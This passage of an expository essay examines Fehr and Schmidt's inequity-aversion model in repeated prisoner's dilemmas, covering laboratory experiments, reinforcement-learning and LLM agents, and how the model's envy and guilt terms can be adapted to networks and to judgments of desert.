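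Alpha is missing from the formula because nobody falls behind while both cooperate, and a player who defects first is ahead. It matters once a player doubts her partner. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that he follows grim trigger and that he always defects. If he always defects, she loses 5α to envy in the first round. Grim trigger is then her better choice only if

δ ≥ 1 − 2/[5(1 + α − β)].

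Game theorists call a strategy that passes this fifty-fifty test risk-dominant. For the four types of people that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, the two thresholds move in opposite directions.

| Alpha | Beta | Lowest δ at which cooperation is an equilibrium | Lowest δ at which it passes the fifty-fifty test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.71 |
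| 4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.91 |

Inequity aversion therefore makes it easier to keep cooperation going and harder to start it with a stranger. The threshold for starting cooperation never drops below the selfish player's threshold of 0.60 as long as alpha is at least as large as beta.

If everyone knows which round is the last, backward induction implies that selfish players should defect from the start, but they may cooperate early if they can pass for fair-minded. Suppose two rounds remain and a player's partner will cooperate in the last one only if she cooperates now. A selfish player earns 3 + 5 = 8 by cooperating and then defecting, and 5 + 1 = 6 by defecting twice. In *Cooperation and signaling with uncertain social preferences*, Duffy and Muñoz-García can sustain only one equilibrium outcome when one player doesn't know whether the other cares about fairness, and in it a selfish player imitates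 a fair-minded one. Early cooperation can thus come from selfish people, which supports Fehr and Schmidt's decision to look for fairness in the last round.

In Rabin's *Fairness in Repeated Games*, fairness influences people most when little money is at stake. Players can therefore cooperate in every round of a prisoner's dilemma with a known end if each round is worth little, however much they earn in total. Fehr and Schmidt's formula has no such effect, because doubling all payoffs also doubles the gaps between them and leaves every threshold above the same.

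### The last round or the running total?

A player could apply the formula to each round's payoffs and add up the results, or add up the payoffs first and apply the formula once to the totals. The two methods agree if the same player is ahead in every round. For example, a player who exploits her partner ten times in a row is 5 ahead in each round and 50 ahead in total, so guilt lowers her utility by 50β either way.

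Comparing total payoffs and comparing payoffs round by round give different results when the lead changes hands. Suppose two players take turns exploiting each other, so that their payoffs are 5 and 0 in one round and 0 and 5 in the next. After ten rounds each has 25, and a player who compares totals feels no envy or guilt. A player who compares round by round loses 5β to guilt in one round and 5α to envy in the next, an average of 2.5(α + β) per round. With an alpha of 1 and a beta of 0.6, her average payoff is 2.5 but her average utility is −1.5. She would prefer mutual defection, which gives her 1 per round.

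Players in this game don't need to take turns, since mutual cooperation pays each of them 3. But taking turns is best for some shared tasks that need only one volunteer at a time. If the temptation payoff were 8 instead of 5, two players who alternated would average 4 each. Players who compare total payoffs would accept this, but those who compare payoffs round by round would prefer steady cooperation unless their alpha and beta added up to less than 0.25.

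Inequity from an early round also persists when players compare running totals. Suppose one player exploits the other in the first round and both defect from then on. Their payoffs are equal in every later round, but the victim trails by 14 to 9 in total after ten rounds and will still be 5 behind after a hundred. Mutual cooperation would not close the gap either. It closes only if the exploiter cooperates in a round where the victim defects.

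A player who compares total payoffs may cooperate to repay a partner she is ahead of. Suppose she is 5 points ahead and expects her partner to defect. Defecting earns her 1 point and leaves the gap at 5, while cooperating earns her nothing but closes the gap, which removes guilt worth 5β. She therefore cooperates if β is at least 0.2, even if she ignores future rounds. If she compared payoffs round by round, she would never do this, because she would lose a point and also fall behind.

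A victim who compares running totals can retaliate without guilt. With a beta of 0.6, a player who compares payoffs round by round would not defect on a cooperator, but one who is 5 behind in the totals would, because she gains 5 and evens the totals. Running totals therefore lead two players towards one retaliation followed by a fresh start. But if the players disagree about the totals, each may believe that the other owes her a round.

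### What people do with lasting partners

Bland, Bochet and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation Under the Shadow of Inequality*, tested whether unequal rewards undermine cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In their experiment, 770 students at Purdue University and the University of Valencia each played ten matches against randomly chosen partners, and a die roll after every round determined whether the match continued. A player who defected alone earned 10 and the other player earned nothing, while mutual defection paid 3 each. Only the reward for mutual cooperation varied between groups.

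The table's predictions for inequity-averse players assume that they compare payoffs round by round, with an alpha of 1.2 and a beta of 0.5, the median values from the Royal Holloway experiment. The last column shows how many people cooperated in the first round of a match when the chance of another round was 0.8.

| Reward for mutual cooperation | Lowest δ for selfish players | Lowest δ for inequity-averse players | Cooperated in first round |
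|---|---|---|---|
| 9 each | 0.14 | 0 | 70 percent |
| 9 and 6, swapping every round | 0.44 | 0.48 | 50 percent |
| 6 each | 0.57 | 0 | 34 percent |
| 9 and 6, always the same way round | 0.57 | 1 | 32 percent |

The selfish model predicts the order correctly, but the inequity model does not. In the bottom row, the inequity model values mutual cooperation at only 6 − 3 × 1.2 = 2.4 for the disadvantaged player, less than the 3 she would get from mutual defection. Cooperation should then be impossible, however long the match is likely to last. Yet people cooperated as often as when both earned 6. When the chance of another round was only 0.1, the rates in these two conditions were again almost equal, at 12 and 11 percent.

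Comparing totals would explain the second row better. Players who swap places stay nearly level and average 7.5 a round, so they should cooperate more than players who earn 6 each. Comparing totals does no better than comparing round by round in the bottom row, where the same player is always ahead and both methods predict that cooperation fails. The experiment is good evidence against round-by-round envy, but it does not show that people keep a running total, because simple self-interest predicts the same order.

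But self-interest does not explain everything these students did. Bland and colleagues had measured each person's alpha and beta beforehand, with the method used at Royal Holloway. People with more guilt generally cooperated more. Cooperation was 9 to 16 percentage points higher at a beta of 1 than at a beta of 0, depending on the analysis. Alpha made no difference, even though its median was 1.5. The researchers suggest that alpha measured in an ultimatum game mostly reflects a reaction to unfair treatment, whereas here the experimenters had set the unequal rewards. This explanation agrees with the evidence that people respond more to others' conduct than to gaps in payoffs.

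Past gaps in earnings did affect giving in a repeated game that Camera, Deck and Porter ran for *Do economic inequalities affect long-run cooperation and prosperity?* (2019). The game had no fixed end, and every round they randomly paired participants and made one of each pair a donor, who could make a gift to the other. Everyone could expect to earn the most if all donors gave, but chance in who became a donor made some people richer than others. Someone who only wanted to earn as much as possible had no reason to consider these differences. Donors nonetheless considered their own past roles, and when they could see the inequality, they discriminated against people who were better off.

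The two results need not conflict. Bland and colleagues' players kept the same partner for a whole match and risked losing that partner's cooperation if they defected. Camera and colleagues' donors met a newly drawn recipient each round, so they may have had less to lose by acting on a grudge against the rich.

Experiments with equal rewards leave more room for inequity aversion. In *Inequity aversion and limited foresight in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Backhaus and Breitmoser reanalysed 12 experiments and found three types of people: defectors, cautious cooperators and strong cooperators. Each type used much the same strategies in every experiment, but when the discount factor was higher, there were fewer defectors and relatively more strong cooperators. People looked only a limited distance ahead, and the values they seemed to place on each situation were compatible with inequity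 aversion. This combination is plausible because, by the formula above, a person who looks less far ahead needs more guilt to cooperate. The evidence is weaker than Bland and colleagues' direct test, because Backhaus and Breitmoser inferred the values from the same choices they were trying to explain.

### Learning agents with a fading memory

Computer scientists had to decide what to compare when they gave inequity aversion to artificial agents. These agents learn by reinforcement, which means they try actions and gradually repeat those that bring more reward. They play in small video-game worlds where an episode may last 1,000 steps and two agents rarely earn anything on the same step. Comparing rewards step by step would make an agent look rich when it eats an apple and poor immediately afterwards.

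Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, solved this with a record of past rewards that fades. At step t, agent j's record is

eⱼ(t) = γλ × eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t),

where rⱼ(t) is the reward it has just received, γ is the discount factor and λ sets how fast the record fades. The reward that agent i learns from is then

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0).

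This is Fehr and Schmidt's formula with records in place of payoffs inside the penalties. If γλ were 0, agents would compare only payoffs from the current step. If it were 1, they would compare running totals. In between, a past gap closes as the record fades, even if nobody makes up for it.

The fading record reduces the penalty for taking turns but does not remove it. When two players alternately earn 5 and 0, the average penalty falls from 2.5(α + β) to 2.5(α + β)/(1 + γλ), so even a very long memory only halves it. Some penalty remains because the agents compare their records after every step, when the player who has just earned 5 is ahead.

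The penalty also repeats for as long as the record lasts. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with an alpha of 5 and a beta of 0.05, which are far from the human estimates. But if a record keeps 95 percent of its value from one step to the next, the penalties for a lead of one apple add up to about 20 times the first one, ignoring discounting. With a beta of 0.05, that total is about the value of the whole apple, so the weights from the two models should not be compared directly.

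Hughes and colleagues, then at the AI company DeepMind, tested groups of five agents in two games. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if someone leaves it to clean a polluted river, which earns the cleaner nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby and never return to an area the agents have stripped, so the group does best if everyone holds back. In both games, an agent could give up 1 point to make another agent lose 50. Ordinary learners failed to cooperate in either game.

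Guilt worked best in Cleanup. When all five agents had this penalty for being ahead, two of them regularly cleaned the river and the group's earnings rose sharply. Envy had no such effect there, since fining an agent for eating apples doesn't teach it to clean. In Harvest, envy worked much better than guilt. One envious agent among five was enough, because it fined agents that took too much, but the group lost much of its earnings to the fines.

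The Harvest result resembles Fehr and Schmidt's lone enforcer, but punishers in Harvest lose only 1 point for every 50 they take away. At that ratio, a single punisher in a group of five needs an alpha of only about 0.09 under Fehr and Schmidt's condition (13). Human participants usually give up a fifth to a third of what they take away, so we can learn little from the game about whether one envious person could police a group at more normal ratios.

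Much of the benefit of inequity aversion comes from the timing of the penalty. Overharvesting brings an immediate reward but does its damage much later, and agents have trouble learning that the damage came from overharvesting. The inequity penalty arrives as soon as one agent pulls ahead. When Hughes and colleagues delayed it, its advantage disappeared. The penalty has a different function in Fehr and Schmidt's model, where players already understand the consequences of their actions.

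The researchers acknowledged that guilty agents are easy to exploit, which is why nearly everyone in the group had to be guilty. They also had to choose the mix of guilty and envious agents by hand. Their agents judged one another by what they had already earned and ignored what they were about to earn.

### Looking ahead, keeping score and comparing unequals

An agent that looks only at past rewards can misjudge one that is doing useful work. For example, an agent that has just cleaned the river has earned little, although apples are about to grow for it. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022), agents instead compared the rewards they expected in the future. These agents were also altruistic, and they earned more and shared rewards more equally than inequity-averse agents in Cleanup and Harvest. Since they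 differed from the inequity-averse agents in both motive and time frame, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looking ahead.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, went further by hiding the other agents' rewards from each agent. Each agent learned from its own experience what situations were worth and used this to estimate how well others were doing. In a version of Cleanup with five agents, inequity-averse agents that estimated both past and future rewards split the apples and the cleaning almost evenly. They collected 12 percent fewer apples than the most productive group, which was made up of benevolent agents that saw the true rewards. However, the poorest agent in that group earned nothing.

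They also did better than agents with Hughes and colleagues' rule, which saw the true rewards, and their poorest agent earned more than twice as much. With a strong guilt penalty, agents under the older rule stopped eating apples altogether. Mohamed and colleagues think this happened because eating an apple made an agent seem much better off than the cleaners, but they did not test this explanation directly. When agents could see only the part of the map around them, their estimates of future reward became unreliable, and the same inequity-averse agents earned nothing unless the researchers gave them a memory of what they had seen.

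A second problem is that the record starts again at zero in every episode. In the five-agent version of Escape Room, another of the games, three agents must each lose 1 by pulling a lever so that the other two can leave and earn 10 each. Nobody can make this fair within one episode. Without a record that carried over, the same three agents pulled the lever every time.

Mohamed and colleagues then gave each agent a "standing ledger", a running average of what it estimated every agent had earned per episode. Agents that had been ahead then valued further gains less. Five inequity-averse agents shared the lever role in all eight training runs, compared with none of eight before. Together they earned 77 percent of the maximum. They fell short because they coordinated poorly, since each agent knew roughly who had done well in the past but not whose turn it was. In the first step, exactly three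 agents pulled the lever only 18 percent of the time, the rate expected by chance if each decided independently. Replacing the estimates with a shared ledger of true earnings barely helped.

The ledger also had to stay off early in training, because when the researchers switched it on from the start, it penalised the first agent that earned anything and cooperation never developed. In Cleanup, where the work is continuous, the ledger brought no clear benefit.

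Records of earnings are even less reliable when agents have unequal opportunities. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, ran Harvest with ten agents, half earning 0.5 per apple and half earning 1.5. Under Hughes and colleagues' rule, the low earners fell behind whatever they did, and learned to stop moving. Under a related rule that compares an agent with the average of the others, low earners attacked high earners to narrow the gap. Neither response depended on whether the high earners had taken too many apples.

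Demir and colleagues address this by measuring each agent against its own range. They subtract the lowest value an agent's record has reached from its current value, then divide by the distance between its lowest and highest values, so every score lies between 0 and 1. In their example, one of two prisoners gets five extra years in every outcome because of an earlier conviction. If both cooperate, they get 1 and 6 years in prison, which looks unfair, but both score 0.67 on their own scales. In Harvest, agents that combined this rule with individually adjusted weights and information passed between nearby agents cooperated more, and low earners no longer singled out high earners. But the range comes from experience, so an agent that others have always exploited has a low maximum, and a small gain can make it seem to be doing very well.

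Language models can show concern for others' payoffs without a built-in inequity penalty. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents based on Google's Gemini Pro bid for a shared resource and choose production levels in a market. Agents told to maximise profit for the current round ended up at the selfish equilibrium. In a ten-round bidding game, two agents with a more cooperative prompt reduced their bids together and came close to the highest possible joint earnings. Much of this cooperation came from the prompt, which explained that lower bids would help everyone and advised the agents to match low bids and punish high ones.

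Yao and colleagues built a formula from the agents' written reasoning and moves. It includes a weight on the other agents' payoffs and a penalty for choosing a different action from theirs. The weight shrinks in proportion to the number of rounds left and drops almost to zero when another agent breaks the cooperative pattern, while Fehr and Schmidt's alpha and beta stay fixed throughout a game. If the formula is right, someone who looked only at the last round, as Fehr and Schmidt did with people, would see almost none of the concern for others that shaped the earlier rounds.

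## With whom should an agent with many neighbours compare itself?

In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, each player compares her earnings with those of everyone else in the game. An agent on a network usually plays only with its neighbours. The simplest adaptation is to add up the gaps between the agent and its neighbours, and to divide by its degree, k, where the original divides by n − 1:

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ/kᵢ × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ/kᵢ × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0),

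where each sum runs over agent i's neighbours. If every agent has a link to every other, k equals n − 1 and the two formulas are identical.

Rezaei, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2024), in *Social preferences on networks*, also divide by the size of the reference group. They take neighbours as the natural group because an agent's choices affect them directly, though in a small network an agent may also compare itself with those further away. Zhang and He (2021), in *Theory and Experiments on a Local Public Goods Game*, add that people may compare themselves with neighbours because they can't see what others earn, or because they care only about how they are doing compared with friends and colleagues.

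Fehr and Schmidt were less sure that people compare themselves only with those they deal with. They expected the answer to depend on social context, closeness and the prominence of particular people. They cite a study by Bewley in which workers in firms without a union compared themselves only within their own firm. Unions, however, compare across firms and even sectors. Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein found in 1996 that wages in other school districts strongly affected bargaining between teachers' unions and school boards, although teachers in different districts hardly deal with one another. Fehr and Schmidt also thought that everyone might compare themselves with an agent in a prominent position. On a network that agent is likely to be a hub, which has many more neighbours than most agents, and the formula's problems appear first at hubs.

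### A hub that has done nothing wrong

In a network of one hub and five leaves, each leaf's only neighbour is the hub. The agents play the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), and each adds up what it earns. If everyone cooperates, the hub earns 15 and each leaf earns 3. A leaf with an alpha of 1 is 12 behind the hub, so its utility is 3 − 12 = −9, although nobody has defected. If everyone defected, the hub would earn 5 and the leaf 1, for a utility of −3, so the leaf prefers mutual defection even though everyone earns less.

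With an alpha of 1, a leaf gains by punishing the hub whenever c is below 0.5. At a cost of 0.2, a leaf acting alone would remove 15 tokens from the hub and pay 3, leaving both with nothing. If all five leaves punished the hub equally, each would remove 2.5 tokens and all six agents would end up with 2.5, for a total of 15 tokens instead of 30.

Guilt also stops sustaining cooperation. In the two-player game, a beta of 0.4 was enough to make a player return cooperation. A leaf that defects on the cooperating hub earns 5 while the hub still earns 12, so the leaf is still behind, feels no guilt, and defects whatever its beta. If the hub defects on everyone, it earns 25 and its leaves earn nothing, so its utility is 25 − 25β, against 15 − 12β if it cooperates. It therefore needs a beta of at least 0.77 to cooperate. With the beta of 0.6 that Fehr and Schmidt gave to their fairest players, it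 would defect on all five leaves.

In networks with hubs, many agents are in the leaf's position. Feld pointed out that your friends have, on average, more friends than you do, a result known as the friendship paradox. *Friendship paradoxes in networks* (2026) explains that agents with many links appear in more neighbourhoods than agents with few, so agents see too many hubs among their neighbours. *The friendship paradox in real and model networks* (2020) notes that if richer people also tend to be more popular, your friends may well be richer than you. When agents add up their earnings from every link, wealth rises with degree almost automatically. In the star, average earnings are 5, but the average agent's neighbours earn 13, because five of the six agents have the hub as their only neighbour.

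Rezaei and colleagues show that inequity aversion can lead agents to settle on the more unequal of two outcomes. In their game, players buy units of a good that also benefits their neighbours. Each player wants access to 12 units in total and buys whatever their neighbours don't provide. On a star with three leaves, selfish players have two stable arrangements. In the first, the centre buys 12 units and the leaves buy none, so with the experiment's payoffs the centre earns 144 points and each leaf earns 204. In the second, each leaf buys 12 units and the centre buys none, so the centre earns 232 and each leaf earns 144.

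If the players are mildly inequity-averse, only the second arrangement survives. A centre that provides everything earns less than its leaves, so envy makes it cut back slightly. The leaves make up the shortfall, which gives the centre a reason to cut back further, and this continues until the leaves provide everything. The gap between centre and leaves is then 88 points instead of 60, and the group earns 664 points instead of 756.

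### Totals or averages

One remedy is for agents to compare what they earn per game. The hub and its leaves all earn 3 per game when everyone cooperates, so the envy disappears. Researchers who simulate games on networks often make the same adjustment. Their simulated agents tend to copy successful neighbours, so the researchers have to choose a measure of success. *Public goods games on any population structure* (2024) averages each agent's payoff over its games to keep payoffs on the same scale whatever the number of neighbours. It also considers total payoffs, which it calls more intuitive for real-world systems.

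An agent's average payoff per game doesn't show how many games it plays. If games take time or effort, the average resembles an hourly wage, and it seems reasonable for a hub that plays five times as many games to earn five times as much. If the links take no effort and came by luck, the hub is just richer, and a comparison of averages misses this.

Averaging payoffs also changes what each game is worth. Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2013), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, observe that it effectively makes agents in different positions play different games. Each game counts for a fifth of the hub's average but for all of a leaf's. If the hub exploits one leaf and cooperates with the other four, its average rises from 3 to 3.4. A leaf that exploits the hub raises its own average from 3 to 5. The hub would have to exploit all five leaves to average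 5.

The table shows what this does to the star if every payoff in the formula is an average. The last two rows are for a leaf with an alpha of 4, the highest value that Fehr and Schmidt assumed.

| | Comparing totals | Comparing averages |
|---|---|---|
| Beta the hub needs to cooperate with five cooperating leaves | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Beta a leaf needs to cooperate with a cooperating hub | none is enough | 0.77 |
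| Cost below which a leaf punishes a hub that cooperated | 0.80 | never punishes |
| Cost below which a leaf punishes a hub that exploited all five | 0.80 | 0.16 |

If the leaf compares total payoffs, it treats the innocent hub and the exploiting hub alike. If it compares averages, it leaves the innocent hub alone, but at the laboratory's usual price of 0.2 it also leaves the exploiting hub alone, because each token the leaf takes lowers the hub's average by only a fifth of a token while the leaf pays the full price. Comparing averages therefore makes exploiters with the most neighbours the hardest to punish.

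An agent could also compare averages but still value its own total, which seems natural because it can spend the total. This works worse, because defecting on all five leaves would then give the hub 25 − 5β, against 15 for cooperating. The hub would need a beta of at least 2 to cooperate, and Fehr and Schmidt assume that beta is below 1.

The choice also affects agents that feel no envy or guilt. Maciejewski and colleagues analysed a star network in which agents are slightly more likely to copy neighbours with higher payoffs. If the star has very many leaves and agents add up their payoffs, evolution favours cooperation when the benefit of helping is more than three times its cost, but if agents average their payoffs, evolution never favours cooperation. The two methods give essentially the same result when all agents have the same number of neighbours.

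Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, moved gradually from total payoffs to payoffs divided by degree on networks with a few very large hubs. The advantage that these networks give cooperators shrank steadily, until cooperation was no higher than on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours. When hubs lead to high cooperation in a simulation, the reason may therefore be that it uses total payoffs.

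### One defector among many neighbours

Equal degrees remove the hub problem but leave another. Suppose an enforcer has k neighbours. One of them has defected and is ahead, and the other k − 1 have earned the same as the enforcer. Fehr and Schmidt's condition (13) gives the highest price at which an enforcer will punish. With k in place of n − 1, a lone enforcer punishes only if

c < α/[k(1 + α)].

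They proved the condition for a single group in which everyone plays with everyone, so using it here assumes that the neighbourhood behaves like such a group.

An enforcer with k neighbours will not punish alone, however envious it is, if the cost c of taking one unit from a neighbour is 1/k or more. For the most envious type in the 1999 population, whose alpha is 4, c must be below 0.2 with four neighbours and below 0.04 with twenty. People in experiments usually give up between a fifth and a third of what they take away, so this type could punish alone with at most three neighbours at the lower cost and two at the higher.

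Other enforcers help if they are neighbours of both the first enforcer and the defector, so that the three form a triangle. If m such neighbours punish the defector as heavily as the enforcer does, they fall behind together with it, and the limit rises to

c < α/[k(1 + α) − m(α + β)].

| Degree k | Limit on c for a lone enforcer (alpha 4) | Fellow punishers needed at c = 0.2 (alpha 4, beta 0.6) |
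|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 7 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 18 |

Triangles make a real difference in small neighbourhoods, but in large ones nearly all the neighbours have to punish the defector. An enforcer with twenty neighbours would need 18 of the 19 who did not defect to be linked to the defector and punish it equally. For enforcers with an alpha of 1 and a beta of 0.6, no number of fellow punishers is enough once they have nine or more neighbours. A star has no triangles, because its leaves are not linked to one another.

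The limit also depends on how the enforcer's payoff compares with those of its other neighbours. If it is behind the defector but ahead of everyone else, paying to punish brings it closer to the others and relieves some guilt. The limit is then α/[α + k − β(k − 1)]. For an alpha of 4, a beta of 0.6 and twenty neighbours, this is 0.32, eight times the limit for an enforcer level with the rest. The formula predicts that agents with few neighbours, or agents who are fairly rich but not as rich as the defector, will do most of the punishing. If payoffs are summed over neighbours, it also predicts that hubs will punish very little. A hub that cooperates with five leaves, one of which defects, earns 12 against the defector's 5, so it feels guilty towards the leaf that exploited it.

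Dilution is a reason to keep the reference group local. If an agent in a population of 1,000 compared itself with everyone, k would be 999, and even with an alpha of 4 it would punish only at a cost below 0.0008. If it compares itself with four neighbours, this limit does not depend on the size of the population.

### What happens without the division by k

Dividing by k has no deep justification. Freer, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab*, describe the same step in models of conspicuous spending as a presumption that the size of the peer group shouldn't matter much. But someone with twenty richer neighbours might well be more unhappy than someone with one.

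Zhang and He add up the gaps without dividing by the number of neighbours. An agent ahead of all k of its neighbours then gains kβ in relieved guilt for each unit of its own money it destroys, so it will destroy money once kβ exceeds 1. Keeping β below 1 no longer prevents this. Four neighbours are enough at the average human β of 0.33 from Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis, and two are enough at a β of 0.6.

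Zhang and He avoid it by requiring that an agent's betas towards all its neighbours add up to less than 1. An agent with more neighbours must then feel less guilt towards each of them, on average, which has much the same effect as dividing by the number of neighbours. Their estimates must also be multiplied by the number of neighbours before they can be compared with betas in the divided formula. In their experiment, the centre of a star with three leaves had an average beta of 0.108 per neighbour, which corresponds to 0.32 in the divided formula. This figure is weak evidence of how guilty people felt, because a model of concern for the neighbourhood's total earnings fitted their choices better than inequity aversion did.

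Dropping the division does not solve the dilution problem either. The enforcer's gain from catching up with the defector is no longer divided by k, but neither is its envy when it falls behind everyone else. The limit on c becomes α/(1 + αk). When α is 4, this is 0.24 with four neighbours and 0.05 with twenty, slightly higher than before but still below 1/k. An agent that ignored its well-behaved neighbours while punishing would escape the limit, but it would no longer be following the formula.

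Dividing by k also differs from comparing oneself with the neighbours' average. Suppose an agent earns 9 and its two neighbours earn 15 and 3. Their average is 9, so an agent that compares itself only with the average feels neither envy nor guilt. Under the network formula, an agent with an alpha of 1 and a beta of 0.6 loses 3 to envy and 1.8 to guilt. Such cases are common in networks with hubs, because an agent of middling degree may have both a hub and a leaf as neighbours.

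Freer and colleagues tested both kinds of comparison in a laboratory. Participants earned money by working and could spend some of it on digital "decals", which their peers could see but which paid nothing. A participant's spending rose about one-for-one with their peers' average. Models with constant weights on envy and pride reproduced this but not how people responded to the spread of their peers' spending. In the best of the seven models, each person compares herself with every peer separately, and each extra unit of distance matters less than the last.

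If envy of earnings works the same way, the linear formula exaggerates how much a leaf resents a hub that is far ahead. However, the participants were competing for status, and the model assumes they enjoy being ahead, whereas Fehr and Schmidt assume that people feel guilty about it.

Inequality among the people someone compares themselves with may also matter in itself. *Referent networks and distributive justice* reports that people judged their rewards less fair when their comparison network was more unequal, and fairer when the rewards were higher. The self-centred formula leaves out gaps between one neighbour and another.

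### Earnings from games the agent does not see

All of these rules assume that an agent can interpret its neighbours' earnings. This was easy in the laboratory games, since players who knew the rules could work out one another's earnings. On a network, a neighbour's earnings also depend on its games with agents the first agent may never have met.

Suppose agent A cooperates with neighbour B, who cooperates in return and earns 3 from the game. B has five neighbours and has earned 15 in total, so 12 came from the other four games. B may have cooperated with all four and earned 3 from each. Or B may have exploited two of them for 5 each and ended in mutual defection with the other two for 1 each. B's total, degree and average per game are the same in both cases, as is its behaviour towards A. The formula therefore gives A the same utility either way, and A could not tell the two cases apart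 from this information.

To tell the cases apart, A would have to know who B's other neighbours are and how those games went. People often don't know who their neighbours' other neighbours are. Breza, Chandrasekhar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2018), in *Seeing the forest for the trees*, asked 4,554 people in 75 Indian villages whether five pairs of households in their own village had social, financial or advice links. The researchers had already mapped almost all the links. Respondents could not offer a guess 46 percent of the time, and their guesses were right 37 percent of the time. Each further step between the respondent and the pair in the network made a "don't know" 12 percentage points more likely. Breza and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people knew much less about the wealth of villagers further away in the network.

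Respondents knew most about the links closest to them, and B's other links are fairly close to A, so A would do better than these averages suggest. But respondents erred systematically. They reported so many nonexistent links that, by the researchers' rough calculation, they overestimated the number of links by at least 38 percent. If A overestimated B's degree by that much and divided B's total payoff by it, a B who had exploited every neighbour for 5 would seem to average 3.6, not much more than an honest cooperator.

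A could avoid this difficulty by comparing only what it and B earned from each other. Each got 3, so a leaf would not envy a cooperating hub. The network would then reduce to separate two-player games, in which a beta of 0.4 is again enough for a player to return cooperation. But A would have no reason to punish B for exploiting anyone else.

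## What makes a neighbour's success unjust?

In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a neighbour who is 10 points ahead bothers an envious agent equally whether it cheated, worked harder or had better luck. The formula does not account for desert, the idea that someone can merit what they earn. Fehr and Schmidt took an equal split as their standard, which suits the laboratory, where nobody has a claim to more than anyone else. It suits networks less well, because agents there differ in their positions and in how they have treated others.

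Some of the field evidence that Fehr and Schmidt cite points to a more demanding standard than equality. Clark and Oswald (1996) used the characteristics of about 10,000 British workers to estimate what each could expect to earn. Other things equal, those with a higher expected wage were less satisfied with their jobs. The benchmark is what similar people earn, so some people can deserve more than others.

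### Four tests

Suppose agent A has four neighbours and plays the usual prisoner's dilemma with each of them (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0). It cooperates with everyone except known defectors. One of its neighbours is B, and A wants to know whether B's success is unjust. It could use any of these tests:

- Total payoff: B has earned more than A in total.
- Payoff per game: B has earned more than A on average.
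- Conduct: B has gained by defecting against someone. Since defecting always pays more than cooperating in this game, any defection counts.
- Proportion: B has earned more than A relative to what it contributed. The simplest measure of contribution is the number of games in which an agent cooperated.

The proportion test comes from equity theory, which the psychologist John Stacey Adams developed in the 1960s to explain how employees judge their pay. In his theory, people compare the ratio of what they get to what they put in with someone else's ratio. Those who get too little for their input feel angry, and those who get too much feel guilty. Equal pay is therefore inequitable if one person did more of the work.

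B might be in one of four situations:

- Honest hub: B has ten neighbours, and everyone cooperates. B earns 30 and A earns 12.
- Exploiter: B has four neighbours. It cooperates with A and two others but defects on V, who cooperates. B earns 14 and A earns 12.
- Poor defector: B and its four neighbours all defect on one another. B earns 4. A, which is one of these neighbours but cooperates with its other three, earns 10.
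- Retaliator: B plays exactly as the exploiter does and earns 14, but V had defected on B in the previous round while B cooperated.

| B's situation | Total payoff | Payoff per game | Conduct | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest hub | Unjust (wrong) | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Exploiter | Unjust | Unjust | Unjust | Unjust |
| Poor defector | Fair | Fair | Unjust (wrong) | Unjust (wrong) |
| Retaliator | Unjust (wrong) | Unjust (wrong) | Unjust (wrong) | Unjust (wrong) |

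The total-payoff test classifies the hub as unjust because it has many neighbours. The conduct and proportion tests classify the poor defector as unjust even though it earns no more than anyone else. A may still have good reason to punish the defector, since it would probably exploit a cooperator if it met one, but that is a reason to punish defection, not success.

This exploiter fails all four tests, but the two based only on payoffs are easy to evade. If B had only two neighbours, A and V, it would earn 8 and pass the total-payoff test. If it exploited V, cooperated with A and ended in mutual defection with two others, it would average 2.5 per game and pass the payoff-per-game test as well. It would still fail the conduct and proportion tests.

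The retaliator, B, fails every test because its moves and payoffs this round are identical to the exploiter's. Adding up two rounds clears B on total payoff and payoff per game, because B earned 9 in the round when V exploited it and so has 23 over both rounds against A's 24. B still fails the proportion test, with 3.29 points per cooperative move against A's 3. With a running total, B would also be wrongly cleared if it recovered its loss from someone who had done it no harm.

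A needs different information for each test. For total payoff, A needs only B's earnings, and for payoff per game it also needs B's degree. For the conduct test, A needs to know B's moves in games that A did not play. For the proportion test, A needs B's payoff and contribution, and must also decide what counts as a contribution. If A counts effort, and links take no effort to maintain, the hub's 30 points look out of proportion after all. To tell the retaliator from the exploiter, A needs to know what V did in an earlier round, although V may not be A's neighbour.

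### Weighting envy by how the lead was won

An agent that can answer these questions could use the answers to weight its envy. The formula below illustrates this by adding a weight w to the network version of Fehr and Schmidt's utility function. It is not a published model.

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ/kᵢ × Σ wᵢⱼ × max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ/kᵢ × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

The weight wᵢⱼ runs from 0, if agent i thinks neighbour j won its lead fairly, to 1, if i thinks the whole lead is unjust. If every weight is 1, the formula is the same as in the previous section. One way to set wᵢⱼ is to divide j's unjust gains by its lead and cap the result at 1. An unjust gain here is the extra 2 points (5 − 3) that j gets by defecting on a cooperator who had done nothing to deserve it. For simplicity, the guilt term has no weight, although an agent might feel guilty only about a lead it had not earned.

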